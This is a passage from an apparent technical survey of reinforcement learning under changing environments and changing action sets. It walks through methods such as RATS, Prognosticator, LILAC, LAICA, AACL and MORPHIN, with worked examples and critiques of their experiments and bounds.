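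The Risk-Averse Tree-Search (RATS) algorithm treats the environment as an opponent. It builds a tree of possible outcomes over the next few steps, in which the agent's choices alternate with the environment's responses. RATS picks the action with the highest value at each choice and assumes the admissible MDP with the lowest value at each response. The agent carries out the best first action, receives the new static MDP, and builds a new tree.

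The search needs the worst admissible MDP at every response, and Lecarpentier and Rachelson give a formula for it. The formula lowers the expected reward by the full k · L_R and shifts probability towards the next state with the lowest value until it reaches the Wasserstein limit. Suppose a robot moves onto a safe cell with a value of 0.5, next to a hole with a value of −1. If L_p is 0.1 and the move is two time steps ahead (k = 2), the limit is 0.2, so the formula moves a probability of 0.2 into the hole. The expected value falls to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the hole were three cells away, the same limit would allow a shift of only 0.067, and the expected value would be 0.4.

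The formula doesn't always find the worst case. Suppose the intended state has a value of 0, a state one cell away has a value of −1, and another ten cells away has a value of −2. With a limit of 1, the formula moves a probability of 0.1 to the distant state, which gives an expected value of −0.2. Moving all the probability to the nearby state is also within the limit and gives −1. RATS can therefore miss a nearby danger because there is a worse one far away, and its worst-case guarantee fails in environments like this.

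RATS's caution comes mainly from its allowance for changes in transitions. Its allowance for changes in rewards has little effect on its choices, because that allowance is the same for every action at a given depth and matters only when some routes end sooner than others. In the example of the two locking rooms, both rooms could lose the same amount of reward, so RATS would still enter the first room.

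Searching the whole tree takes a lot of computation. With four actions and three possible outcomes for each, a tree six steps deep has about three million (12⁶) branches at the bottom. If the task continues beyond that depth, RATS must estimate the remaining return. Lecarpentier and Rachelson show that setting these estimates to 0 causes an error of up to γ^d / (1 − γ) at the root, where d is the depth. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a depth of 6, the bound is 5.3, which is large when no return can exceed 10.

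### The slippery bridge

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS in 2019 on a small grid. The agent starts between two goals, each with a reward of 1, and must cross a bridge to reach either. The goal on the right is closer, so it is more valuable under the discount factor of 0.9. Falling into a hole gives −1 and ends the episode.

At first, every move works as intended. Over time, an agent that moves left or right becomes more likely to end up where "up" or "down" would have taken it, until the probability reaches 0.45. The parameter ε controls which bridge becomes slippery. It is the left one at ε = 0, the right one at ε = 1, and both equally at ε = 0.5.

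RATS searched to a depth of 6, enough to reach the end of the task. One baseline planned at every step as if the current MDP would never change, and another had full information about the future. The first baseline always started by going right, toward the nearer goal, which is better if nothing changes, while RATS always started by going left.

The table gives the average returns that Lecarpentier and Rachelson report. The figures in brackets are the conditional value at risk, the average return in the worst 5% of episodes.

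| Planner | Left bridge slippery | Both partly slippery | Right bridge slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATS | −0.026 (−0.81) | −0.032 (−0.81) | 0.67 (0.095) |
| Present model only | 0.48 (−0.90) | −0.46 (−0.90) | −0.78 (−0.90) |
| Knows the future | 0.47 (−0.90) | −0.077 (−0.81) | 0.66 (−0.033) |

Caution lowered the return by about 0.5 when the left bridge became slippery and raised it by about 1.45 when the right one did. The left route was evidently safer even when slippery, because RATS's return there was close to zero, while the planner that took the slippery right bridge usually fell.

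The planner that knows the future maximises the expected return, so no other planner should beat it on average. RATS or the present-model planner is slightly ahead of it in every column, which must be chance. With only 96 episodes, differences of a few hundredths mean little.

A fall on the second step gives a return of −0.9, and a fall on the third gives −0.9² = −0.81, so the better tail figures for RATS in the first two columns probably mean only that its agent fell one step later. RATS avoided most of the bad outcomes only in the last column. The first column also includes falls on the right-hand bridge, which should have stayed safe according to the experiment's description.

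RATS must be given the current static MDP at every step, and it stays pessimistic however much the agent learns. In an adaptive tree search published in 2024, the agent instead learns the changed transitions from its own experience and plans pessimistically only in states where it is still unsure of them.

### Forecasting how a policy will perform

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, forecast a policy's future returns without modelling the environment. In their setting, the transitions and rewards change between episodes but stay fixed within each one. If they change smoothly, the expected return of any given policy also changes smoothly, so the agent can treat that policy's past returns as a time series and extrapolate.

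To compare candidate policies, the agent has to know how each one would have performed in old episodes, which it can't run again. Importance sampling estimates this from what the agent actually did. If β is the policy that the agent followed in episode i, the estimate for another policy π is

Ĵᵢ(π) = Σₜ γᵗ · rₜ · [π(a₀ | s₀) / β(a₀ | s₀)] · … · [π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)]

Each reward counts for more if π would have been more likely than β to take the actions that led to it. Suppose an episode in M1 lasts one step and the agent tosses a coin to choose between left and right. For a policy that goes left with probability 0.9, the estimate is 1 × 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the coin came up left and 0 if it came up right. These average 0.9, the policy's true expected return. The agent only needs to store its actions and the probabilities with which it took them.

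The next step is to fit a curve to the estimates and read off its value for the next episode. With three past episodes and a straight line, the least-squares forecast for episode 4 is

Ĵ₄ = −⅔ · Ĵ₁ + ⅓ · Ĵ₂ + 4⁄3 · Ĵ₃

The weights add up to 1, but the oldest episode has a negative weight. This makes sense if, for example, M1 drifts towards M2, so that the reward for left falls by 0.2 per episode and the reward for right rises by 0.2.

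| Policy | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Forecast for episode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

"Always left" was better in every episode so far, so any method that averages past performance with positive weights ranks it higher, even if the method gives recent episodes more weight. The forecast correctly ranks "always right" higher. The poor result of "always right" in episode 1 raises its forecast, because it makes the upward trend steeper.

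Chandak and colleagues' algorithm, Prognosticator, adjusts the policy in the direction that most increases the forecast. In the example, let p be the probability of going left. Raising p would have increased the expected return by 1 per unit of p in episode 1, by 0.6 in episode 2 and by 0.2 in episode 3. Every past episode therefore favours a higher p. The slope of the forecast is

−⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.6 + 4⁄3 × 0.2 = −0.2

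so the algorithm lowers p. In episode 4, going left will indeed pay 0.2 less than going right.

Extrapolation amplifies noise. If the three estimates have independent errors of equal variance, the variance of the forecast is seven times that of a simple average. When a straight line is fitted to many episodes, the factor falls to about four. Chandak and colleagues prove that the forecast is still correct on average if the environment doesn't change. Their proof assumes that the estimates from different episodes are independent, which isn't true if the agent keeps revising its policy in response to the data.

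Importance sampling adds noise. In a ten-step episode, an agent that chooses left or right by coin toss goes left every time with probability 1/1,024. When it does, the last reward is multiplied by 1,024 in the estimate for "always left"; otherwise it is multiplied by zero. A second version of the algorithm, Pro-WLS, gives little weight to an episode that the candidate policy would rarely have produced, instead of counting it as a return near zero. This introduces some bias but reduces the noise.

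Prognosticator also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. Like the probing episodes in DARLING, this randomness keeps the agent trying actions that may have improved. It also keeps the agent's records useful for estimating how well other policies would perform. If frequent updates are impractical, the agent can maximise the average forecast over all the episodes until the next update.

### Three simulated tests of forecasting

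In 2020, Chandak and colleagues compared their method with two others, one that fine-tunes the policy on only the latest episodes and one that gives all past episodes equal weight. They ran each task at several speeds of change, including zero.

In the recommender task, a user's interest in each item rises and falls with the seasons. All the methods did about equally well when nothing changed. As the changes became faster, both competing methods got worse quickly, while the two versions of Prognosticator declined much less. The results were similar in a task where an agent chases a moving goal on a plane, except that weighting all the data equally worked best when the goal stood still.

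The hardest task used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent sets insulin doses. Each episode is one day for a virtual patient, whose sensitivity to insulin and other characteristics swing between two settings. Doses can take any value in a range, which makes importance sampling much noisier. The basic version of Prognosticator did no better than the method that uses all data equally. Pro-WLS performed best at every speed of change.

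Two features of the tests probably make the method look better than it is. The changes in the recommender and diabetes tasks are cyclic, and the fitted curves were sums of sine and cosine waves, which suit cyclic changes. The paper also reports only the best result for each algorithm on each task, after trying 2,000 combinations of settings. An agent with one life cannot tune itself this way, and Chandak and colleagues found their method sensitive to how strongly it rewards randomness.

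They also state that the change must not depend on the agent's own actions and that the performance of every policy must change smoothly. The 2023 work on action-dependent environments mentioned earlier relaxes the first condition for evaluating policies.

The forecaster adapts slowly when the environment changes abruptly. Suppose M1 lasts for 100 one-step episodes and then becomes M2, and the agent fits a straight line to exact estimates. It needs 17 episodes of M2 before "always right" has the higher forecast. An agent that weights all its data equally would need more than 100, while the change detector RL-CD switched after four bad steps in the earlier example.

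### Inferring the hidden quantity

An agent that relies on forecasts has to keep changing its policy, and it stores nothing to reuse when earlier conditions return. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, instead train one policy that takes a description of the environment as an extra input. If the agent can predict that description, it can act without changing the policy.

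They describe the environment as a dynamic-parameter MDP. Each episode i has a hidden parameter zᵢ, a list of numbers that determines its transitions and rewards. The parameter changes from one episode to the next with probabilities p(zᵢ₊₁ | zᵢ), which the agent cannot influence. This resembles the hidden-mode model, except that the parameter changes only between episodes and can vary continuously, so the designer doesn't have to fix a number of modes.

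If the agent could see z, it could add z to the state and use an ordinary algorithm. Xie and colleagues' method, Lifelong Latent Actor-Critic (LILAC), learns to estimate z with several neural networks. Before each episode, one network predicts z from the estimates for earlier episodes, and the policy uses this prediction throughout the episode. Afterward, an inference network uses the record of the episode, τ, to produce a better estimate of its z. The agent then trains on stored episodes, each paired with its own estimate.

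Labelling the data with z lets the agent keep all of it and use it to train a single policy. Without the label, an old episode with the goal on the left would contradict a new one with the goal on the right.

The training objective is the sum of two parts. The first teaches the networks to describe the environment:

Σᵢ { Σₜ E[log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, zᵢ)] − KL( q(zᵢ | τᵢ) ‖ p(zᵢ | zᵢ₋₁) ) }

The log term is large when another network can use z to reproduce the episode's transitions and rewards, so z has to capture whatever differs between episodes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q, the estimate made after the episode, and the prediction made before it. Keeping it small forces the estimates to change from episode to episode in a way the agent can predict.

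The second part is the reward, with a bonus for random behaviour that helps exploration:

Σₜ E[rₜ − log π(aₜ | sₜ, zᵢ)]

Without the KL term, an agent could describe past episodes accurately and still have no idea what z will be in the next one.

### What LILAC could predict

Xie and colleagues built simulated tasks in which a policy has to change to do well:

- A robot arm must reach a target it can't see. After every episode, the target moves 0.5 radians around a circle of radius 0.1.
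- A two-legged running robot, Half-Cheetah, has a target speed of 1.5 + 1.5 sin(0.5i) in episode i. In a harder version it also faces a wind of 10 + 10 sin(0.2i).
- A small four-legged robot carries a changing load, so that its mass is 1 + 0.75 sin(0.3i).
- An agent collects food in an endless flat world while the wind and the size of its steps change every 100 steps. It has no resets, but it knows when the changes happen.

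In all of them, LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than three established algorithms. Soft actor-critic and PPO each learned a policy that was a compromise between the conditions. For the robot arm, the best compromise is to hover at the centre of the circle, always 0.1 away from the target. The third algorithm, SLAC, is designed to infer hidden information from the first steps of each episode, and its returns rose and fell with the cycle.

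Predicting the target's next position matters in this task because an arm that went to the previous episode's target would miss the new one by about 0.05, half the error of hovering at the centre. LILAC's performance hardly changed when Xie and colleagues varied the target's movement from 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode, although the error from using the old target would have grown from 0.02 to 0.08. With a fixed target, LILAC did as well as soft actor-critic.

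In all these tasks, however, z is an exact function of the episode number and repeats in a cycle. A network that has seen a few cycles can in principle predict the next value perfectly. The experiments don't test drift with a random element, which the model allows, or a jump to conditions the agent has never met. They also used only three runs per method. The word "structured" in the title of the conference version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Continual Structured Non-Stationarity* (2021), describes the kind of change the method requires.

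Xie and colleagues list as a limitation that z stays fixed during each episode, which may be unrealistic. They suggest updating the estimate of z during the episode by combining the prediction with what the agent has seen so far. They also suggest that a version of the method could detect changes at unknown times. Neither their study nor that of Chandak and colleagues compares forecasting with inference experimentally.

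### Sequence models that adapt from context

A sequence model can make the same kind of inference without a separate z. In-context reinforcement learning uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The transformer reads a record of the agent's recent states, actions and rewards and outputs the next action. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it can adapt only through this record.

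Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a transformer can match the best algorithms for changing environments. The transformer learns to imitate an expert algorithm, which labels each step of recorded interactions with the action it would have taken. The expert uses the scheduling and restarts of MASTER, which runs many copies of a base algorithm over different lengths of time.

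Their proof constructs a transformer that imitates those operations. Parts of the network hide old data to create windows of different lengths, and others reset the stored information when a test finds a change. After T steps the regret is at most about

√(JT) or Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T, whichever is smaller,

plus two terms for imperfect imitation. J is one more than the number of changes and Δ is their total size. These are the optimal rates for bandits.

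To make the other terms negligible, the theorem requires a number of training records proportional to T³ log T and an imitation error of at most 1/T³. For 1,000 steps, that is about seven billion records, ignoring a constant factor. The network's hidden layers would need a width on the order of T log T divided by the error, or 10¹³ units. No model has layers anywhere near that wide, although Chen and colleagues comment that modern language models readily meet both conditions. The theorem therefore proves that suitable weights exist for some enormous network, but not for a transformer of ordinary size.

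The regret bound is also mainly relevant to bandits. Chen and colleagues measure regret against the highest immediate reward available in any state at each step. If a robot has to walk ten steps between rewards, no policy comes close to that benchmark. Their measure of change covers only rewards, while the 2026 survey of in-context reinforcement learning lists seven components that can change, including rewards. The main term is MASTER's regret bound, so the error that Gerogiannis and colleagues reported in MASTER's proof in April 2026 affects this theorem too.

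The experiments used a 16-layer version of the language model GPT-2, trained on simulated bandits with ten actions per round. In one test, the agent's rewards jumped from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 3 to 4 for two short periods. If the jump preserves the ranking of the actions, the best action stays the same, and the agent only has to ignore the jump.

In the other, harder test, a cosine wave multiplied the rewards, so the best action became the worst whenever the wave turned negative. The model trained on waves with periods of 200, 100, 67 and 50 rounds and was then tested on periods of 56 and 40 rounds. It matched two standard bandit algorithms and their MASTER versions, and sometimes beat them. The 40-round wave was faster than any in training, which is some evidence that the model learned to adapt rather than memorising the four training periods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that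 they tested only linear bandits and two families of competing algorithms.

### Slow memories for gradual change

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (May 2026) suggests that an agent can cope with gradual change without predicting it or estimating its cause. The agent keeps several copies of what it has learned and updates them at different speeds.

Successor features divide the value of an action into two parts:

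Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The vector ψ contains the expected discounted amount of each feature the agent will encounter, and w contains the reward per unit of each feature. Suppose a maze has a green box worth 1 and a yellow box worth −1. If the expected discounted number of visits after an action is 0.8 for the green box and 0.1 for the yellow one, the action's value is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the rewards are swapped, the agent can keep ψ and change w, which gives a value of −0.7 for the same behaviour.

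Changing transitions don't allow this shortcut, because ψ itself becomes outdated. The researchers therefore protect ψ with a method based on a model of how connections between brain cells stabilise. The network has a chain of up to nine copies of the parameters for ψ. Only the first copy learns directly from rewards. After each update, every copy moves slightly towards its neighbours:

uₖ ← uₖ + ηₖ · [gₖ₋₁ · (uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ · (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)]

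Here uₖ is the k-th copy, ηₖ sets its speed and the g terms set the strength of the links. Later copies change more slowly. After a brief disturbance alters the first copy, the slower ones pull it back toward its earlier state, while a lasting change gradually reaches them all. The agent doesn't need to know when the environment changes.

In one experiment, the agent walked through four rooms with a slippery floor. A random action sometimes replaced the one it chose, with a probability that followed a noisy wave. The rewards for two boxes also swapped between tasks. In the other experiments, simulated robots learned to walk or run while their mass changed every ten episodes. The competing methods either protected old knowledge or reset parts of the network to make room for new learning.

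The methods that protected old knowledge consistently did better than those that reset parts of the network, and the chain of successor features did best overall. When variations in mass were 25% of the largest the simulator could handle, protecting ordinary action values with the same kind of chain worked best, but successor features did better at 50% and 100%. Six or nine copies generally worked better than three, and enlarging the competing methods' networks did not eliminate the difference.

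The researchers conclude that when change is gradual, forgetting limits agents more than an inability to learn. Their evidence supports this for environments that keep returning to similar conditions. The main tests used a noisy wave, and one alternative used a random process that drifts back towards an average, so knowledge from earlier conditions was bound to be useful. In a machine that wears out permanently, slow copies would preserve knowledge of a state that never returns, and resetting might work better.

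The comparison with resets is also weak because one of the two methods reset the last layer only once, halfway through training. The researchers measured returns but not the ability to learn, so they can't tell whether the agents with resets learned quickly and then forgot. The chain of copies works only with plain gradient descent, because the popular optimiser Adam disrupts the copies' different speeds, and each extra copy adds computing time.

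## When the sets of actions and states change, 2018 to 2026

The agents in the previous section correct outdated numbers. When M1 becomes M2, a table of action values still has one entry for left and one for right, and the agent only has to revise them. If a third action, "up", appears, the table has no entry for it, and a neural network with two outputs can't choose "up" however long it trains. Replacing a position sensor with a camera causes a similar problem, because the network's inputs no longer match what the agent observes.

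### Actions that come and go at random

The easiest case is a fixed list of actions that are not always available. In online advertising, the ads that can appear for the same search vary because campaigns expire and budgets run out. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) extends an ordinary MDP by randomly drawing the set of available actions each time the agent enters a state, with probabilities that depend only on that state. An action has the same effect whenever it is available.

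Their example has two states. In state 1 the agent can stay or go to state 2, and both give a reward of 0.5. In state 2, "down" gives 0 and is always available, while "up" gives 1 but is available only with probability p. Both lead back to state 1. A planner that assumes every action is always available alternates between the states, because it predicts rewards of 0.5 and 1. If p is 0.2, this earns 0.35 per step on average, and with a discount factor of 0.9 its return from state 1 is 3.58, compared with 5 for staying in state 1 forever.

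Boutilier and colleagues show that the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP if the state includes the set of available actions. This is correct but unwieldy, since 20 actions have about a million subsets and each state could split into that many. They avoid the explosion by noting that the value of taking an action does not depend on which other actions happen to be available at that moment. The agent can therefore keep one value per state and action, as usual, and average over the possible subsets:

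V(s) = E_A [ max over a in A of Q(s, a) ]

Suppose a state has three actions worth 10, 8 and 5. The first two are each available half the time, independently, and the third is always available. The state is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.25, whereas a planner that ignored availability would value it at 10. The best policy ranks the actions in each state, and the agent takes the highest-ranked one available.

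Q-learning needs only a small change. When it estimates the value of the next state, it takes the maximum over only the actions that were available there. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this method converges to the optimal values under the usual conditions, and report using a neural network version for advertising and recommendations at commercial scale.

The reduction depends on chance drawing a fresh subset at every visit. This doesn't hold for an ad whose campaign has expired, which will still be unavailable an hour later. In the two-state example, suppose chance decides once and for all whether "up" is available. The agent should go to state 2 once to find out. If "up" is there, it should alternate forever, for an average of 0.75, and otherwise it should stay in state 1. The best action in state 1 depends on what the agent saw in state 2, so a fixed ranking is no longer enough.

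### Actions that nobody has seen before

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) handles changing action sets by putting every future action on one list from the start. The designer must therefore know all those actions in advance, but a shop, for example, can't list the products it will sell in ten years.

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, defined a "lifelong MDP" that starts with no actions. At the start of any episode, a batch of new actions may be added to those already available, at irregular intervals and with no limit on the total. The states, the rewards, the discount factor and the effects of existing actions stay the same. *Action Pick-up in Dynamic Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also lets the action set grow while everything else stays fixed.

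If new actions had nothing in common with old ones, experience would not help the agent to use them. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that every possible action, including those still to come, corresponds to a point e in a space of features. For a tutorial video, the features might be its topic, difficulty and length. The agent sees only a label, such as "video 812", and has to work out the rest. Actions with similar features must have similar effects:

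Σₛ′ |P(s′ | s, e₁) − P(s′ | s, e₂)| ≤ ρ · ‖e₁ − e₂‖₁

The right-hand side is a constant ρ times the distance between the two actions, which is the sum of the differences in their features. This is a Lipschitz condition like those on gradual change, but across actions instead of time.

Rewards in this model depend only on the state, so to fit M1 with its new action "up", we add a state for each action. The agent enters that state by taking the action and receives the corresponding reward there. "Left" and "up" then lead to different states with certainty, so the left-hand side is 2, the largest possible value. With ρ = 0.1, the two actions must be at least 20 apart, and knowing about one reveals nothing about the other.

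### What the missing actions cost

Chandak and colleagues bound how much an agent loses because some actions have not arrived yet. They compare the best policy that uses the available actions with an ideal policy that can use every possible action. If ε is the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one, and no reward exceeds R_max in size, the loss is at most

γ · ρ · ε · R_max / (1 − γ)²

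The theorem as printed defines ε using only distances among the available actions, and *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), a review of the group's work at Adobe, repeats that definition. It can't be right, because if an agent had two nearly identical actions, ε and the bound would be tiny even if the best action were missing and resembled neither of them. The proof uses the distance from any possible action to the nearest available one, and it holds with that definition.

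Take a discount factor of 0.9, ρ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and rewards of at most 1. The proof follows the ideal policy but replaces each missing action with the nearest available one:

1. Each replacement changes the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 in total.
2. These changes accumulate over time. The discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state shifts by at most 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 times as much, or 0.045 in total.
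3. The discounted weights on all rewards add up to 10, so the return changes by at most 0.45.

The best policy with the available actions is at least as good as this imitation, so the agent loses at most 0.45 out of a possible return of 10.

The bound weakens quickly as the discount factor approaches 1. At 0.99 it is 49.5, about half of the largest possible return. Keeping ε small also takes many actions when actions have several features. If one feature ranges from 0 to 1, ten evenly spaced actions bring every possible action within 0.05 of an available one. A regular grid needs 400 actions to do this for two features and 27,000 for three.

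As more actions arrive, the gaps between them should fill in. Chandak and colleagues conclude that the loss shrinks to zero if every part of the feature space always has some chance of receiving new actions. Their proof also assumes that new actions come independently from one unchanging distribution, although the model allows the distribution to vary. Without that assumption, the chance of a new action in some region could fall so fast that none ever arrives there.

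### Separating the decision from the list of actions

LAICA, the algorithm Chandak and colleagues propose, splits the policy into two parts. The first uses the state to select a point in the feature space, which amounts to selecting the kind of effect the action should have. The second maps that point to one of the available actions. When new actions arrive, the first part keeps its size and its learned parameters, and only the second needs new parameters.

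The agent doesn't know the features, so it has to infer them from what the actions do. A third network, the inverse model q, sees a state s and the next state s′ and guesses a point e that would explain the transition. The map φ then has to name the action a that the agent actually took. Training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[log φ(a | e)] − λ · KL(q(e | s, s′) ‖ p(e))

The first term rewards correct predictions of the action. The second keeps the points close to a standard distribution p, with a strength set by λ. Two actions that move the agent in nearly the same way end up close together, because they give the inverse model nearly the same transitions. Suppose a robot has learned to head north when its goal is in that direction, and an unfamiliar button moves it 0.9 metres north. Once the map has placed the button near the other northward actions, the robot can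 use it without relearning when to go north.

This training needs no rewards, and predicting actions from transitions usually takes much less data than learning a policy. Each time new actions arrive, LAICA takes random actions for a while, updates the map and the inverse model, and freezes the map. It then improves the first part of the policy with an ordinary policy gradient method.

An imperfect map causes a further loss. Chandak and colleagues extend the bound by adding an error δ to ρ · ε, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the effects of the real action and those of the action the map selects is at most δ²/2. In the example above, keeping this extra loss to 0.45 requires a divergence of at most 0.0000125 for every state and action. The training reduces the average divergence over the transitions the agent has seen, so it can't guarantee a limit like this for every state and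 action.

### A maze and two recommender systems

Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA on three problems. In each one, they randomly split the actions into five sets, started with one set, and added the others at regular intervals.

In the maze, the agent has eight actuators around it that can each be on or off, which gives 256 combinations. Each combination moves the agent by the sum of the individual pushes. Every step has a small penalty, and reaching the goal earns a reward.

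The other two problems are simulators of Adobe products, built from records of users' clicks. In one, the agent recommends a sequence of videos from 1,498 tutorials, and in the other it suggests which of 1,843 tools a user of media-editing software might want next. The records contain 29 million clicks for the tutorials and 1.75 billion for the tools. According to Theocharous and colleagues, only 5% of items carry a reward, so the agent has to plan several recommendations ahead to reach one.

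One baseline started learning from scratch after every change, while the other kept its network and added outputs for the new actions. The better version of LAICA performed almost twice as well as either baseline on all three problems. The second baseline kept what it had learned but was slow to benefit from new actions, and in the maze it sometimes never found the goal.

It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from coping with change. LAICA was already ahead before the first new actions arrived, because learning the features of actions also helps when there are many of them, even if the set stays fixed. Theocharous and colleagues report that, with a fixed set of actions, a related method earned up to twice the return of a standard one in one of the same two simulators and up to three times in the other.

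The random split also suits LAICA, because a random fifth of the tutorials covers roughly the same topics as the rest, so most new actions resemble old ones. Chandak and colleagues do not expect it to work well when new actions are unrelated to earlier ones, such as tutorials on a new subject.

After each change, LAICA learned the map from 500 random runs in the maze and 2,000 in each simulator. Random runs are harmless in a simulator, but Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* that exploratory actions on a real system are rarely without consequence. A shop using LAICA would have to make thousands of random recommendations to its customers each time its stock changed.

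### Adding is cheaper than changing

A slight change in what an old action does takes more computing to handle than a new action, although the new action looks more disruptive. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) considers a program that has solved an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. The MDP then changes in the smallest possible way, with one action in one state becoming slightly more likely to lead to one next state and slightly less likely to lead to another. The program must keep its estimate of the optimal value roughly right through a long series of such changes.

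Papadimitriou and Peng prove that, with S states, A actions and H steps, the average time per change has to be close to S · A · H, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of the problem's size. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a million. The result holds even if the program only has to distinguish an optimal value of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100. In the worst case, a tiny change therefore requires almost as much work as going through the whole problem again.

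The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under SETH, no algorithm achieves a fixed saving in the exponent, such as 2^(0.99n) steps, for every k. SETH is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Another problem takes as input two collections of n sets, B₁ to Bₙ and C₁ to Cₙ, whose elements come from a small pool. The task is to determine whether some C lies entirely inside some B or all the overlaps are tiny. Earlier researchers had shown that if SETH holds, no method is much faster than comparing every pair, which takes about n² steps.

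Papadimitriou and Peng turn this problem into a changing MDP. The agent chooses one of the sets B, lands on a random element of it, and receives a reward if that element belongs to the current C. The optimal value is therefore the largest fraction of any one B that lies in the current C.

For example, let B₁ = {1, 2} and B₂ = {3, 4}. If the current C is {1, 3}, either choice succeeds half the time and the optimal value is 0.5. Changing C to {3, 4} takes two small edits, one for element 1 and one for element 4. The agent can then choose B₂ and always succeed, so the optimal value rises to 1.

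The program can go through all n C sets this way and look for a high value. Because the pool is small, this takes only slightly more than n edits. If each edit took much less than n computing steps, the whole procedure would take much less than n² steps, which SETH rules out.

The full proof needs two refinements. When C lies inside a set B that is L times larger, it covers only 1/L of B, so the agent gets L attempts, and at least one succeeds with probability above 0.63. Papadimitriou and Peng also spread the B sets over different states, actions and steps, which raises the computation time per edit to nearly S · A · H.

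The lower bound assumes SETH. Papadimitriou and Peng described the hypothesis as widely accepted in 2023, but related hypotheses about running times were disproved in October 2026, so wide acceptance is now weaker support. Disproving SETH would remove the lower bound but would not necessarily provide a fast way to update a solution.

Adding actions takes much less computation, and this result does not depend on SETH. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose average time per added action is about H⁵/ε³, ignoring logarithms, where ε is now the allowed error in the value. With ten steps and an error of 0.1, that is about 100 million operations, regardless of the number of states. With a billion states and ten actions, S · A · H would be 100 billion.

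The saving is possible because a new action can never lower a state's value, since the agent can ignore the action. The value can only rise, from 0 to at most H. The algorithm passes an increase on to earlier states only when it exceeds ε/(4H), so each state's value triggers at most 4H²/ε rounds of updates over the whole series. When existing actions change, values can rise and fall indefinitely, so this limit does not apply.

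Near-exact answers take a lot of computation even when actions are only added. In the proof, each round adds actions that are slightly better than all the earlier ones. The agent switches to the new actions, so adding them has the same effect as changing the old ones. The differences are so small that they matter only when the answer must be very precise, so the faster algorithm can ignore them.

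These results cover computing a solution, not learning from experience. For instance, the algorithm for new actions samples many outcomes of each one, which an agent with a single life can't do. The lower bound describes the worst case for tables of values, and Papadimitriou and Peng leave open whether it extends to neural networks and other approximations. They suggest that a practical agent could explore a little after each change and restart from scratch when this stops helping. This gives some support to the restarting algorithms with regret bounds, which people usually justify by the data they need rather than their computing time.

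### Actions that disappear

Removing an action can lower values, so the argument that additions take little computation does not apply to removals. Changing an action is equivalent to removing it and adding a new version. If an algorithm could handle every mixture of additions and removals with little computation, it could also handle changes with little computation, so SETH rules out both.

An old policy may be undefined after a removal, as the earlier example of M1 without "left" showed. A natural fallback with LAICA is to choose the available action whose effect is most similar to that of the missing one, which Chandak and colleagues suggested but did not test. If one of the ten evenly spaced actions disappears from the middle of the range, the largest distance to an available action doubles to 0.1, and their bound on the performance loss rises from 0.45 to 0.9.

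Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested removing actions as well as adding them in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*. Their method, AACL, separates the policy from the list of actions much as LAICA does. When actions disappear, it blocks their outputs. When the agent retrains the map from features to actions, a penalty discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier action sets, so the agent can still use those sets if they return.

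In a small grid world, an agent was trained on tasks with 3, 5 and 7 actions, either in that order or in reverse. The score was the average return on all three tasks at the end of training. An agent with access to all the action sets throughout scored 0.94.

| Method | Actions added | Actions removed |
|---|---|---|
| AACL | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Separate training for each task | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Continued training of one network | 0.86 | 0.52 |
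| Masks that protect old parameters | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Replay of old experience | 0.73 | 0.11 |

Most methods did far worse when actions disappeared. This may be partly because the score also counts failures on past tasks, as in the robot arm tests of Birkbeck and colleagues. An agent that adapted perfectly to the three remaining actions but forgot how to use the other four would lose points, even though those four were no longer available.

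AACL's lead was larger in two video games with actions removed, but so was its gap to an agent with access to all the action sets. In Bigfish, AACL scored 10.0, the next best method 3.0, and the agent with full access 24.8. In Atlantis, the scores were about 32,800, 19,500 and 297,000, respectively. Pan and colleagues did not compare AACL with LAICA, the method most similar to it.

They don't train one policy on the union of all the action sets because the designer would have to know every set in advance, and the best policy for the union may not be the best for any particular set. They still gave the competing methods the largest action set from the start, because those methods can't run without it.

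### New actions and new goals together

In all the work above, an action that stays available keeps its effects and rewards. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) also lets the rewards change. Its method, MORPHIN, is a version of Q-learning with a single table of values. When an action arrives, MORPHIN adds a row of zeros to the table. It also tracks the total reward per episode and treats the environment as changed if this shifts by more than a threshold. After either event, the agent explores at random again, then gradually less.

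MORPHIN also learns faster from large surprises. Its learning rate is

α* = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + e^−(|error| − k))

where the error is the difference between the value the agent expected and the one its latest step suggests.

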